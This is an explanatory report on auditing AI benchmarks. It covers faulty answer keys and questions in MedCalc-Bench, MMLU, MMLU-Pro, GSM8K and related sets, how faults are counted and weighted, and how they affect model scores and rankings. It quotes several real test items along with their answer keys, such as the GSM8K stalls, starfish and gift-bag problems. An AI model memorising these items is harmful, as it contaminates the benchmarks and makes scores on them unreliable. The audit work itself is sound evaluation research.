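MedCalc-Bench asks for medical scores and other values calculated from a patient's notes, such as a score for the risk of bleeding. To produce the answer keys, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes and a program calculated the result. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found several kinds of error in these keys. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein. One program counted a value twice when calculating a coma score. Another key included a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

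The researchers used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose which of the 1,047 test items to show physicians. Five runs of the model recalculated each answer from the notes without access to the key. The runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 items. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the key by more than 5%, and for another 66, the new answer was that the value couldn't be calculated. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set.

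Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the items with the largest disagreements, in most cases without seeing either answer. Their answers matched the original key on 10 items and the new answer on 37. Because the researchers had picked the most disputed items, these figures don't give the error rate of the whole benchmark. They show that the new answers were usually better where the two conflicted, though on at least three items the physician agreed with neither. Only one physician checked each item, so any mistake that physician made would have counted as the correct answer.

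Ye and colleagues kept the items whose answers nobody could calculate and changed their key to "N/A". MedCalc-Bench has no fixed options, so the only other change needed is to tell models that they may decline to answer. Items that used to reward a made-up number then test whether a model can detect missing information.

Correcting the answer keys changed scores far more than filtering MedQA did. In February 2026, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items with the original keys, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected ones. But physicians had checked only a small part of the corrections, so some of the gain could come from mistakes that the tested models share with Gemini. The 50 items with physicians' answers are a safer basis for comparison. On these, a small model scored 51.9% when trained on the new answers and 38.4% when trained on the original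 keys.

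## MMLU questions sorted by whether they have one, several or no correct answer

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to United States law, so no single profession could check it as physicians checked MedQA. Mai and Liang (2024) point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that almost every language model of the time came with an MMLU score.

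MMLU-Redux, an audit by Gema and colleagues, sorts questions by how many of their options are correct. Fourteen annotators, all members of the research team, read 100 randomly drawn questions per subject. The first release, in 2024, covered 30 subjects, and the conference version of April 2025 covered all 57, or 5,700 questions. The sample includes every test question in college chemistry, which has only 100, but only about one in fifteen in professional law.

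### One real question down each branch

The annotators checked the question first, then its options, then the number of correct answers and finally the key.

One question in MMLU's logical fallacies set reads, in full, "All things that are spoiled are inedible. Timothy is spoiled. So, Timothy is inedible." In the original source, students were instructed to pick the fallacy in each of a group of such passages, and the instruction appeared above the group. MMLU includes the passage without that instruction, so the item contains an argument but no question. It is classified as "bad question clarity".

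Two astronomy questions pass the first check but fail the second because the copying software dropped the superscripts from powers of ten in their options, turning 10^16 into 1016. The questions still make sense, but a solver has to guess the original options.

One professional psychology question has no correct answer because "0.12" was miscopied as "0.42". A solver who works out the right value won't find it among the options.

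As an example of a question with several correct answers, Gema and colleagues give one about which country lies in both Europe and Asia. The options are Russia, Turkey, Kazakhstan and Georgia, and they list Russia and Turkey as correct. Kazakhstan also has land on both sides of the Ural river, the usual boundary, so at least three options are correct. The question belongs in the same category either way, but an editor who relied on their count and replaced only Turkey would leave both Russia and Kazakhstan as correct answers.

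A virology question about the current best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks fails only the last check. The answer in the source quiz is to rebuild scientific and medical infrastructure and train staff, but MMLU's key is to send in European and American army teams. The annotators marked MMLU's key as wrong. The word "current" also ties the question to a particular time, since the best way to prevent an outbreak depends on which vaccines exist.

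### Looking up the original source

The annotators traced questions to their sources where they could, which often showed whether a wrong answer key was a copying error. All the electrical engineering questions come from one website, and MMLU has the wrong key for two of them. Two high school statistics keys also differ from those on the practice site the questions came from. Most virology questions come from the student resources of a textbook, *Human Virology*. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are easy, such as one that describes a pandemic and asks for the term. Gema and colleagues take this as a sign of copying errors, since a textbook is unlikely to get such questions wrong.

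In other subjects the annotators had to look up the facts themselves. Almost every question in "global facts" needed an outside source. The annotators checked 18 questions against Our World in Data and 15 against the Pew Research Center, both of which publish social statistics.

An answer key can match its source and still be wrong, so an annotator who only compared the two would have missed all of the following problems. The errors in formal logic were already on the publisher's website, and MMLU reproduces them exactly. Some questions on logical fallacies use the term "solid slope" fallacy, which the annotators could trace only to one set of online flashcards. Some keys in abstract algebra rely on a definition in which a ring (a set with an addition and a multiplication) needn't contain a multiplicative identity, an element that acts like the number 1. Most modern textbooks require one,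 and under their definition some of the answers change.

Some verdicts also depend on how strict the annotator is. In one accounting question, the keyed answer is $242,000 and the exact result is $241,843. A strict annotator would say no option is correct, but a solver who does the calculation will still pick the keyed one. The annotators also counted a psychology question as faulty because it relies on a racial stereotype. That is a good reason to drop the question, but it doesn't change how many of its options are correct.

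### Faults by type and subject

Gema and colleagues found 338 faulty questions across all 57 subjects. The table below gives the counts by type for the 30 subjects in the first release. Each subject's row covers 100 questions, and the last row covers all 3,000.

| Subject | Unclear question | Unclear options | No correct answer | Several correct answers | Wrong key | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
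| Virology | 14 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 33 | 57 |
| Logical fallacies | 14 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 26 |
| College chemistry | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| Professional law | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Business ethics | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Formal logic | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Human aging | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Global facts | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| All 30 subjects | 85 | 24 | 30 | 35 | 84 | 258 |

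Only a quarter of the faulty questions have either no correct answer or several correct answers. Unclear questions and questions with a wrong answer key are each more common than those two types combined.

The faults cluster by subject because each subject drew on only a few sources. Virology and college chemistry account for 54 of the 84 wrong keys. Professional law, where many answers depend on interpretation, and formal logic account for 20 of the 35 questions with several correct answers. Every faulty question in business ethics is unclear. Several of these originally listed statements and asked which were true, but MMLU kept only the last statement. Nine of the 30 subjects, among them anatomy and high school geography, had one faulty question or none. The faulty questions therefore make an MMLU virology score a very poor measure of knowledge but hardly affect an anatomy score.

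The counts are less certain than they look in a table. The first release has 12 faulty questions in high school macroeconomics, nine of them with unclear options. The notes to the full version describe only three, one with two identical correct options and two that ask the solver to fill in a blank without showing where it is. The team evidently changed its mind about most of the others. In college mathematics, the one faulty question went wrong when MMLU's makers cut its options from five to four, but the table lists it as an unclear question. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' biases may have affected the labels, and that covering so many subjects properly would require a wider range of experts.

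### From the sample to the whole of MMLU

Gema and colleagues wrote that more than 9% of the questions they examined were faulty, but estimated the rate for the whole of MMLU at 6.49%. The higher figure dates from the first release and was slightly too high even then, since 258 of the 3,000 questions, or 8.6%, were counted as faulty. Most of the 27 subjects added later had far fewer faults. Prehistory, medical genetics and high school computer science had none, and human sexuality, the worst of the new subjects, had 17. Across all 57 subjects, 338 of the 5,700 sampled questions were faulty, or 5.9%.

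The step from 5.9% to 6.49% comes from weighting. Every subject supplied 100 questions to the sample, but some subjects are much larger than others, and a large subject should count for more in an estimate for the whole benchmark. Virology and professional law are a convenient example:

| Subject | Test questions | Faulty in sample | Estimated faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57% | 95 |
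| Professional law | 1,534 | 18% | 276 |
| Both | 1,700 | | 371 |

The unweighted average of the two rates is 37.5%. Weighting by number of questions lowers it to 21.8% (371 faulty questions out of 1,700), because nine-tenths of the questions are about law, which has the lower rate. Across all of MMLU, weighting slightly raises the estimate, since professional law makes up about 11% of the test and has a higher rate of faults than most subjects.

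The law questions also limit the precision of the estimate. Finding 18 faulty questions in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 25%. That uncertainty alone moves the estimate for the whole benchmark by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction, so the second decimal in 6.49% is not meaningful. The data support nothing more precise than "six or seven in a hundred", even before allowing for disputed verdicts.

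### Which faults cost a model points

Removing the faulty questions raises scores by very different amounts in different subjects. In the first release, Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model by Anthropic, scored 0.54 on all the virology questions and 0.88 on the sound ones. In logical fallacies, its score rose only from 0.90 to 0.96. These figures imply that it matched the answer key on just over a quarter of the faulty virology questions, hardly better than guessing, but on nearly three-quarters of the faulty questions in logical fallacies.

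The type of fault probably explains the gap. When the key to a virology question is wrong, a model that knows the subject loses the point. The question about Timothy's argument lacks an instruction, which is a fault under the annotators' rules, but a model can work out the task from the options, which are presumably the names of four fallacies, so the fault has little effect on its score. Unclear questions in business ethics are harder because statements are missing from them, and by the same calculation Claude 3 Opus matches the key on only about 4 of the 14 faulty questions.

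In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that this may be evidence of memorisation, because a faulty question shouldn't lead anyone to the keyed answer. That argument works when the keyed answer is wrong, but most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have several correct answers. A model that knows the subject can still choose the keyed answer to these questions about half the time, without having seen them before.

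Even so, memorisation may well play a part. Balepur and colleagues used their tool BenchMarker to check a sample of MMLU questions and found that 45% appear online, word for word or nearly so. Ten models averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest. Questions that circulate online could also be easier, so the ten-point gap may not be due entirely to memorisation.

### Jumps that removing questions cannot produce

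Gema and colleagues also concluded that faulty questions change the ranking of models. They compared scores on all of a subject's questions with scores on only the sound ones. The largest changes are in human sexuality, where one model falls from 0.91 to 0.43 and one of Google's Gemini models rises from 0.37 to 0.94.

Simple arithmetic rules out faulty questions as the cause. Suppose a model gets c questions right out of n, and an auditor then removes r of the questions. The model has at most c right answers among the n − r that are left, and at least c − r. In human sexuality, the audit removed 17 of 100 questions and left 83:

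- A model with 91 right answers keeps at least 74 of them, so its score can't fall below 74/83, or 0.89.
- A model with 37 right answers has at most 37 among the sound questions, so its score can't rise above 37/83, or 0.45.

The limits are a little wider if the first score covers all 131 of the subject's test questions, because a model might do better or worse on the 83 sound ones than on the rest. A score of 0.91 on 131 questions means 12 wrong answers. Even if all 12 were among the 83, the model would score 0.86 on those 83. A score of 0.37 means at most 49 right answers, so the model could score at most 0.59 on the 83. The reported scores, 0.43 and 0.94 respectively, are far outside these limits.

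The models must therefore have given different answers on the two occasions, or their answers must have been scored differently. The scores on all questions come from HELM, a public leaderboard run from Stanford University. According to Mai and Liang, HELM shows a model five worked examples and requires it to reply with a single letter. Any difference in the prompt or in the handling of replies can shift a score. In their comparison, HELM's scores differed from the developers' published scores by up to five percentage points on the same questions.

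A content filter could explain the Gemini score, though nobody has confirmed this. According to Google Cloud's *process blocked responses*, a filter can stop a prompt before it reaches the model, and the reply then contains no answer. Questions about sex could easily trigger such a filter. HELM's release notes mention improved handling of blocked Gemini content, so its developers had run into the problem. If one run counted blocked questions as wrong and the other had the filter off, the same model could score 0.37 in the first and 0.94 in the second.

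For the model that fell to 0.43, the error is more likely in the second run. The model may have refused to answer some questions or replied in a format that the scoring program couldn't parse. Mai and Liang had that formatting problem with Claude 3, which answered in full sentences until they told it to give only a letter.

The ranks in this comparison are also flawed, because a model's first rank is its place on the entire HELM leaderboard and its second is its place among only ten models. A model can therefore move from fifteenth to fifth without overtaking any other.

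The first release ranked the same ten models both times, and its changes are smaller. Gema and colleagues single out virology, where a model called Palmyra X v3 rises from fourth to first. But its fourth place on the full set of questions was part of a six-way tie at 0.56. Only 43 virology questions were left after the audit. Palmyra X v3 and PaLM 2 tied for first on those with 40 right, and the lowest score was 36, so a single question could have changed the order.

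Even here, removing questions can't explain every change. In business ethics, GPT-4 rises from eighth place with a score of 0.79 to third with 0.93. The subject has 100 questions, 86 of them sound, so 79 right answers could give GPT-4 at most 79/86, or 0.92. At least one of its answers must have changed between the two scores.

To isolate the effect of faulty questions on a model ranking, researchers have to score the same saved answers with and without the questions in doubt, and compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of questions at random. Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on samples from 12 benchmarks and then dropped every question that broke at least two of the 19 writing rules in their rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.927 with the old one, where 1 means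 an identical order, compared with 0.986 after random removal.

This is better evidence that flawed questions can change how models rank, though it covers poorly written questions in general, not just invalid ones. The control is also imperfect, because part of the shift may come from the changed mix of benchmarks. Every sampled question from HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the most likely continuation of a text, broke two or more rules, so the filter removed that benchmark entirely, while random removal kept its share.

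### MMLU-Pro and its extra options

MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, keeps some of the original questions, adds others, and raises the number of options from four to as many as ten by using distractors written by a language model. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro.

Some of that drop comes from distractors that are correct. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the answer marked correct is "zero". The language model added the option "does not change", which means the same thing.

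BenchMarker flagged 10% of the MMLU sample and 22% of the MMLU-Pro sample for having more than one correct option. The share of questions with implausible distractors, which a solver can dismiss without knowing the subject, rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro. The options added in MMLU-Pro therefore made some questions unfair and added little difficulty to others.

An individual distractor written by the model may be no more likely to be accidentally correct than an original one. A four-option question has three distractors, and a ten-option question has nine. If 10% of four-option questions have an accidentally correct distractor, and each distractor carries the same independent risk, then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of ten-option questions would have one. The observed rate is lower, at 22%. A person checking a ten-option question has three times as many wrong answers to rule out, whoever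 wrote them.

The flagged questions can't explain the whole fall in scores. If an extra 12% of questions have two correct options, and a strong model half the time picks the one the answer key marks wrong, it loses about six points. The average fell by 16 points, so most of the fall appears to reflect real added difficulty, or at least to have other causes.

The reliability of these percentages depends on the accuracy of BenchMarker, whose judges are language models. Each judgment covers one question and one rule, and the prompt gives the rule's definition with three flawed and three flawless examples. To test the judges, a researcher labelled 3,419 question-rule pairs by hand. A second researcher independently labelled 950 of them and agreed with the first more than 80% of the time. The researchers avoided crowdworkers because earlier work had found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts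 in a quarter of cases.

The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, but a judge that always answered "not flawed" would have managed 74%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each judge gives each verdict, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that never finds a flaw scores 0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.53. On 4,123 existing labels for questions from university exams, Gemini scores only 0.33. For the full audit, Balepur and colleagues used whichever model had the highest kappa on each rule.

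At this level of agreement, the flagged shares are rough estimates. BenchMarker flagged several correct answers in 10% of its MMLU sample, while MMLU-Redux found them in only 35 of 3,000 questions, or 1.2%. Annotators who stop at the first fault will miss some cases, but that can't explain an eightfold difference, since the MMLU-Redux annotators found a fault of any kind in only 8.6% of the questions. The model judges probably mark a second option correct too often. The rise from 10% to 22% is more credible than either figure, because the same judge, with the same tendencies, produced both.

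### Repairs that add new flaws

GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, made mainly by filtering out bad questions. As intended, the share of questions flagged for several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%. But the share in which the grammar of the question and its options doesn't match rose from 68% to 79%. A mismatch doesn't make a second option correct, so GoldenSwag has more valid questions than HellaSwag even though its overall BenchMarker score for writing is slightly worse.

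Balepur and colleagues also tested whether language models could repair questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They gave three models the questions and the flaws that BenchMarker had found in them, and asked each model for corrected versions. BenchMarker then checked those versions. Before the repair, 97% of the questions broke two or more writing rules.

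| Model making the repair | Still breaks two or more rules | Breaks no rule | Has a flaw the original didn't have |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 68% | 26% | 62% |

All three models fixed many flaws, but each also introduced new ones into more than half of the questions. Claude Sonnet produced the largest number of flawless questions and also the largest number with a new flaw. The models had a list of each question's flaws, so they didn't have to find them. Finding flaws is also hard for models. When Gema and colleagues asked models to identify the faulty questions in MMLU-Redux, even the best did poorly.

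The new flaws can be breaches of any of the 19 rules, and the published totals don't separate a second correct answer from an awkward phrase. BenchMarker's errors also inflate the last column, because a flaw it wrongly flags only in the new version counts as a new one. The experiment used a single simple prompt and made no second attempt after the check. Balepur and colleagues propose repeating the cycle, with BenchMarker checking each new version until it finds no flaws. A person would still have to count the correct options at the end, since repeated rewriting may only replace the flaws BenchMarker detects with ones it misses.

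## GSM8K and other nearly solved benchmarks checked where models fail

On many older benchmarks, the best models now match the answer key on nearly every question, and the score alone can't show whether the few misses are the models' mistakes or faults in the questions. The usual example is GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The best accuracy on it rose from about 34% at its release in 2021 to 96.8% by 2024, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call such a benchmark *saturated*. They tend to blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder test, and some developers have stopped reporting GSM8K scores for new models.

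A model that scores 95% on a benchmark of easy word problems may be failing one problem in twenty, which is a lot for work such as invoicing, or it may have solved every problem and lost points only because 5% of the answer keys are wrong. To tell these cases apart, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples of fifteen saturated benchmarks until, as far as they could tell, a perfect score was possible. They call the results *platinum benchmarks*.

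### Reading every question that a model missed

The fifteen benchmarks cover mathematics, logic, tables, reading comprehension, common sense and images. The researchers drew random samples from the larger ones, including 300 questions from GSM8K, and gave each question to several language models. They then read every question that at least one model had missed. Strong models' answers should differ from the key when the key is wrong, and from one another when the question is badly written. The method can't catch a flawed question if every model gives the keyed answer.

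The readers corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions, since many of these have no simple fix. The final comparison covers 24 models and settings available in January 2025, and the researchers inspected every error these made. Most of the questions are easy enough to check without specialist knowledge.

Reading comprehension benchmarks and VQA v2.0 needed different treatment. In reading comprehension, the solver writes an answer instead of choosing one, and several wordings can be right. One key gave an actress's name as "Salma Hayek Pinault", so the researchers added "Salma Hayek" to the accepted answers. When a question allowed too many answers to list, they removed it. VQA v2.0, a set of questions about photographs, stores ten crowdworkers' answers per question instead of a single key. The researchers used only the yes/no questions and answered every sampled one themselves.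 The photographs come in pairs chosen to offset common biases, and the researchers dropped both members of a pair if either was ambiguous.

### Ten stalls or twenty

One GSM8K question contradicts itself. It begins with ten stalls of 20 cows each, and then a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The solver must find how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls, since each gets four new cows, and 176 if there are twenty, since each gets two.

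Another question is ambiguous. Two children catch starfish, sea horses and clownfish, and the question asks how many fish they caught. The answer key is 32, which includes the starfish, but starfish aren't fish, and without them the answer is 17.

A question from MMLU's high school mathematics set lacks the information needed to answer it. Its whole text is "A curve is given parametrically by the equations", followed by four options, including π and 2π. The text gives neither the equations nor what the solver should find about the curve.

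One of the wrong keys is in SVAMP, another set of word problems. Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question asks how many he brought, and the key is 9 instead of 6.

### Counts for nine of the benchmarks

The last column of this table gives the share of the models' errors on the original sample that came from faults in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Rekeyed | Errors due to the benchmark |
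|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| HotPotQA (questions across two passages) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (questions on one passage) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
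| VQA v2.0 | 600 | 352 | all answered afresh | not comparable |

Saturation therefore doesn't reliably show whether the remaining errors come from the models or the benchmark. On SQuAD2.0, models averaged 56 errors on the original sample and 10 after the cleaning, so most of their apparent failures were due to faults in the benchmark. On the Winograd questions, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

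SQuAD2.0 did so badly partly because it includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether a model will decline, and crowdworkers wrote many of these by altering answerable ones. One apparently replaced "is" with "isn't" and produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

MMLU-Redux, another audit, also covers 100 of the mathematics questions from MMLU. The two teams' labels agree on 99 of them. On the other, an MMLU-Redux annotator had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This agreement is weak evidence of how well the teams would agree on faulty questions, because the subject has hardly any.

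### Five per cent of GSM8K, or nine

Vendrow and colleagues write in their introduction that 5% of GSM8K is faulty, but their counts give 27 of 300 questions, or 9%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because at a true rate of 5% a sample of 300 would contain about 15 faulty questions, and well under one in a hundred such samples would contain 27 or more.

Counts from larger samples also support the higher figure. GSM8K-Platinum, the revision of the full test set, keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 questions, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026). The revision removed the other 8.3% and also corrected the answers to some of the questions it kept. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the revised labels for 997 of the questions and counted 88 (8.8%) as invalid, although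 they too repeat the 5% figure in their introduction. That figure may come from an earlier stage of the platinum project.

*KisMATH* (2025) used a different procedure and found far fewer faulty questions. It compared the keys of 1,000 GSM8K questions with the answers of a single strong model, OpenAI's o3, and the disagreements led to 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions, 2% in all. Nearly all of the difference from the platinum sample comes from badly written questions, which make up 0.9% of the *KisMATH* sample and 8.7% of the platinum one. A strong model can often guess what the writer meant, so its answer may match the key even when the question is ambiguous. Using two dozen models, some of them much weaker, flags more such questions for review, and the MIT readers were probably also stricter.

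The platinum figures confirm that models cope with most of these questions. Cleaning the GSM8K sample reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so the average model was marked wrong on only about five of the 27 faulty questions. A model can therefore score above 95% even though 9% of the questions are faulty.

### Errors that survived the cleaning

Each of the 24 models and settings still made at least one mistake on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made one each, Mistral Small made 19, and the average error rate was 1.9%. Most models were perfect on the three simplest arithmetic sets, but none was perfect on all the benchmarks.

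Some of the failures are on problems a child could solve. In one, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 friends and the bags cost $2 each, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24. Ten of the models answered $18, apparently because they subtracted the absent quarter twice.

Once the faulty questions are removed, the remaining errors can also reveal patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737 buses, then added one because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". The researchers generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake most often when the correct answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when it was prime. Other models had trouble with questions that ask which of two events happened second. On 100 generated examples, three models named the first event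 more than 85% of the time, although random guessing would have been right half the time.

Vendrow and colleagues describe every remaining error as genuine, but that depends on their judgment of the questions. In one SQuAD2.0 passage, contractors have utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, to avoid damaging the lines. The question asks what digging a foundation prevents damage to. The platinum key is that the passage doesn't contain an answer, because marking the lines, not digging, prevents the damage. Twenty of the models and settings answered with the utility lines. The researchers count this as twenty failures, while a more lenient judge might call the question badly worded and remove it.

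### Newer models on easy questions

The newest models in the platinum comparison are from January 2025. *SEAL* (2026), a study of saturated benchmarks, reports scores of about 96% to 98% on the original GSM8K for models from 2025 and 2026. These scores still don't show how many of the misses are genuine failures. A model that scores 97% on the full test misses about 40 of the 1,319 questions. If all 40 are among the 110 that the platinum revision removed, the model has no genuine failures. If none are, it fails 3.3% of the sound questions.

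Newer models still make mistakes on easy questions that people have checked. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple tasks, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly four times each in an average of only 85.8% of the groups. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

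These scores don't carry over to GSM8K, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model failed. As with ImageNet, that selection also picked up bad questions. Four people attempted the first question in each of 315 groups, without a calculator or a search engine, and the researchers dropped the 64 groups in which fewer than three succeeded. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, scoring problems or variants that had changed the task.

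### Items on which the better models do worse

Reading every question a model missed is practical when models miss few questions. On a benchmark where they fail half the questions, it would mean reading most of the test. Truong and colleagues instead look for questions with an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. The table below illustrates this with six invented models, from the strongest (A) to the weakest (F), and five invented items. A 1 means the model matched the answer key. Items 1 to 4 are sound, and item 5 has a wrong key.

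| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.68 | −0.41 | |
| Sum of covariances with other items | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.50 | |

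Item 4 has the most failures, but the only two models that got it right are among the best, which is what one expects of a hard question. Item 5 has a wrong key, and half the models matched it, including the two weakest, because a model that makes the same mistake as the key is marked correct.

The *item-total correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the models' results on one item and their total scores. It is positive when models that get the item right tend to do well overall.

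The *tetrachoric correlation* is an estimate of how strongly two items are correlated, on the assumption that a model answers each item correctly when a hidden continuous quantity for that item passes a threshold. The correlation is between the two hidden quantities. If a is the number of models that got both items right, d the number that got both wrong, and b and c the numbers that got only the first or only the second right, the correlation has the same sign as ad − bc. For items 2 and 5, this is 1 × 0 − 3 × 2 = −6, so the correlation is negative. Truong and colleagues average an item's tetrachoric correlations with all the other items. The estimates become unstable when one of the four counts is zero, as it is here, which is one reason to use many models.

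The *item scalability coefficient* is the sum of an item's covariances with all the other items, divided by a measure of how much that sum would vary by chance. The covariance of two items is the share of models that got both right, minus the share expected if the items were unrelated. For items 2 and 5 it is 1/6 − 4/6 × 3/6, or about −0.17. The last row of the table gives the sums before division, since dividing doesn't change their sign.

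All three statistics should be positive, or at least not negative, if a single ability explains the results. Truong and colleagues derive this from the common practice of reporting one average score per model. If that score captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, the chance that model i gets item j right must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

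P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. Higher ability raises the chance of success on every item. Once ability is fixed, the answers to different items are independent, so two items can be related only through ability, and that relation can't be negative.

Real benchmarks can break this assumption without containing a bad question. If a test mixes skills and the models that are good at one are poor at another, a sound item can correlate negatively with the rest. Language models are also an awkward sample, because there are few of them and many share training data and design. In trials, the researchers found that the flags became more accurate as they added models and developers, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

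### What experts found among the flags

Truong and colleagues took the answers of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks from the HELM leaderboard. They ranked the questions in each benchmark by average tetrachoric correlation and had people review the 50 most suspicious. The reviewers included two medical professionals for the three medical sets, a psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment for GSM8K, and a native Thai speaker for ThaiExam. They confirmed 42 of the 50 flags (84%) on the benchmark where the flags were most accurate.

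Some of the confirmed questions have faults that can favour weaker models. In AIR-Bench, a safety test, one prompt in mock-Australian slang asks for a character who is a scheming "bird tech entrepreneur" from South Asia. A model that understands "bird" as slang for a woman risks writing the harmful stereotype that the test penalises, while a model that takes the word literally writes about birds and scores better. In ThaiExam, the software that read the printed exam misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar numeral three. As a result, in a question about how many nouns a passage contains, the option marked correct reads three instead of seven.

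The GSM8K reviewer found 16 invalid questions that the platinum revision had missed. Some faults in GSM8K are plain arithmetic errors, as in a question where four girls raise $750, $430, $300 and $700. The total is $2,180, but the key is $2,280. Other faults are more debatable, as in a question where a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The key subtracts $4,200 each year to get $7,400. The reviewer called this wrong because the loss should apply to the car's current value, which gives about $9,861, but one could also call the question ambiguous.

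These verdicts don't match the categories used in other audits. Truong and colleagues also list the question about the missing curve equations, but they label it "incorrect answer key" because none of the options is an equation. They give the same label to questions with several correct options, so it covers no-answer and multiple-answer items as well as wrong keys.

They also count a question as invalid if the scoring program rejects correct answers to it. One GSM8K problem asks for the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". The question and its key are correct, so only the program needs fixing. In HELM's version of GSM8K, people judged about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid. Grading problems made up 93% of these, and only about two questions were ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Randomly chosen questions would therefore often count as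 invalid too, so a high rate of confirmed flags is less impressive than it would be if only faulty questions counted.

### DeepSeek-R1 from third-last to second

Truong and colleagues report that revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score to second place. The Stanford AI Lab repeats the example in its summary of the work. Neither account includes the model's scores or details of which corrections changed its rank.

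Faulty questions alone could hardly have caused such a jump. If DeepSeek-R1 had answered 97% of the 909 sound questions correctly and missed all 88 invalid ones, it would still have scored 882 out of 997, or 88%, before the revision. A model with that score would be unlikely to rank third from the bottom if the ranking covered all 90 models in the GSM8K data, which vary widely in size and age.

Scoring problems are a likelier cause. HELM's program takes the last number in a reply as the answer, so a model that solves the problem and then repeats a figure from the question gets no credit. The second rank may also come from a separate run, the platinum comparison, which used its own prompts and asked for answers in a fixed format. DeepSeek-R1 made only one mistake on GSM8K in that run. If so, the two ranks are based on different sets of answers, and removing bad questions accounts for only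 part of the change.

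## Humanity's Last Exam and the repair of flawed expert questions

The researchers who cleaned GSM8K could read every question a model missed, because the questions were easy and the misses few. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is much harder. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. Specialists in many subjects wrote the questions, each with an answer and a rationale for it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a question went to human review only if leading models failed it. Contributors, who could win prizes, made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. According to Scale AI, expert review then cut these to 3,000 for the first public release. The exam now has 2,500.

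### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong keys

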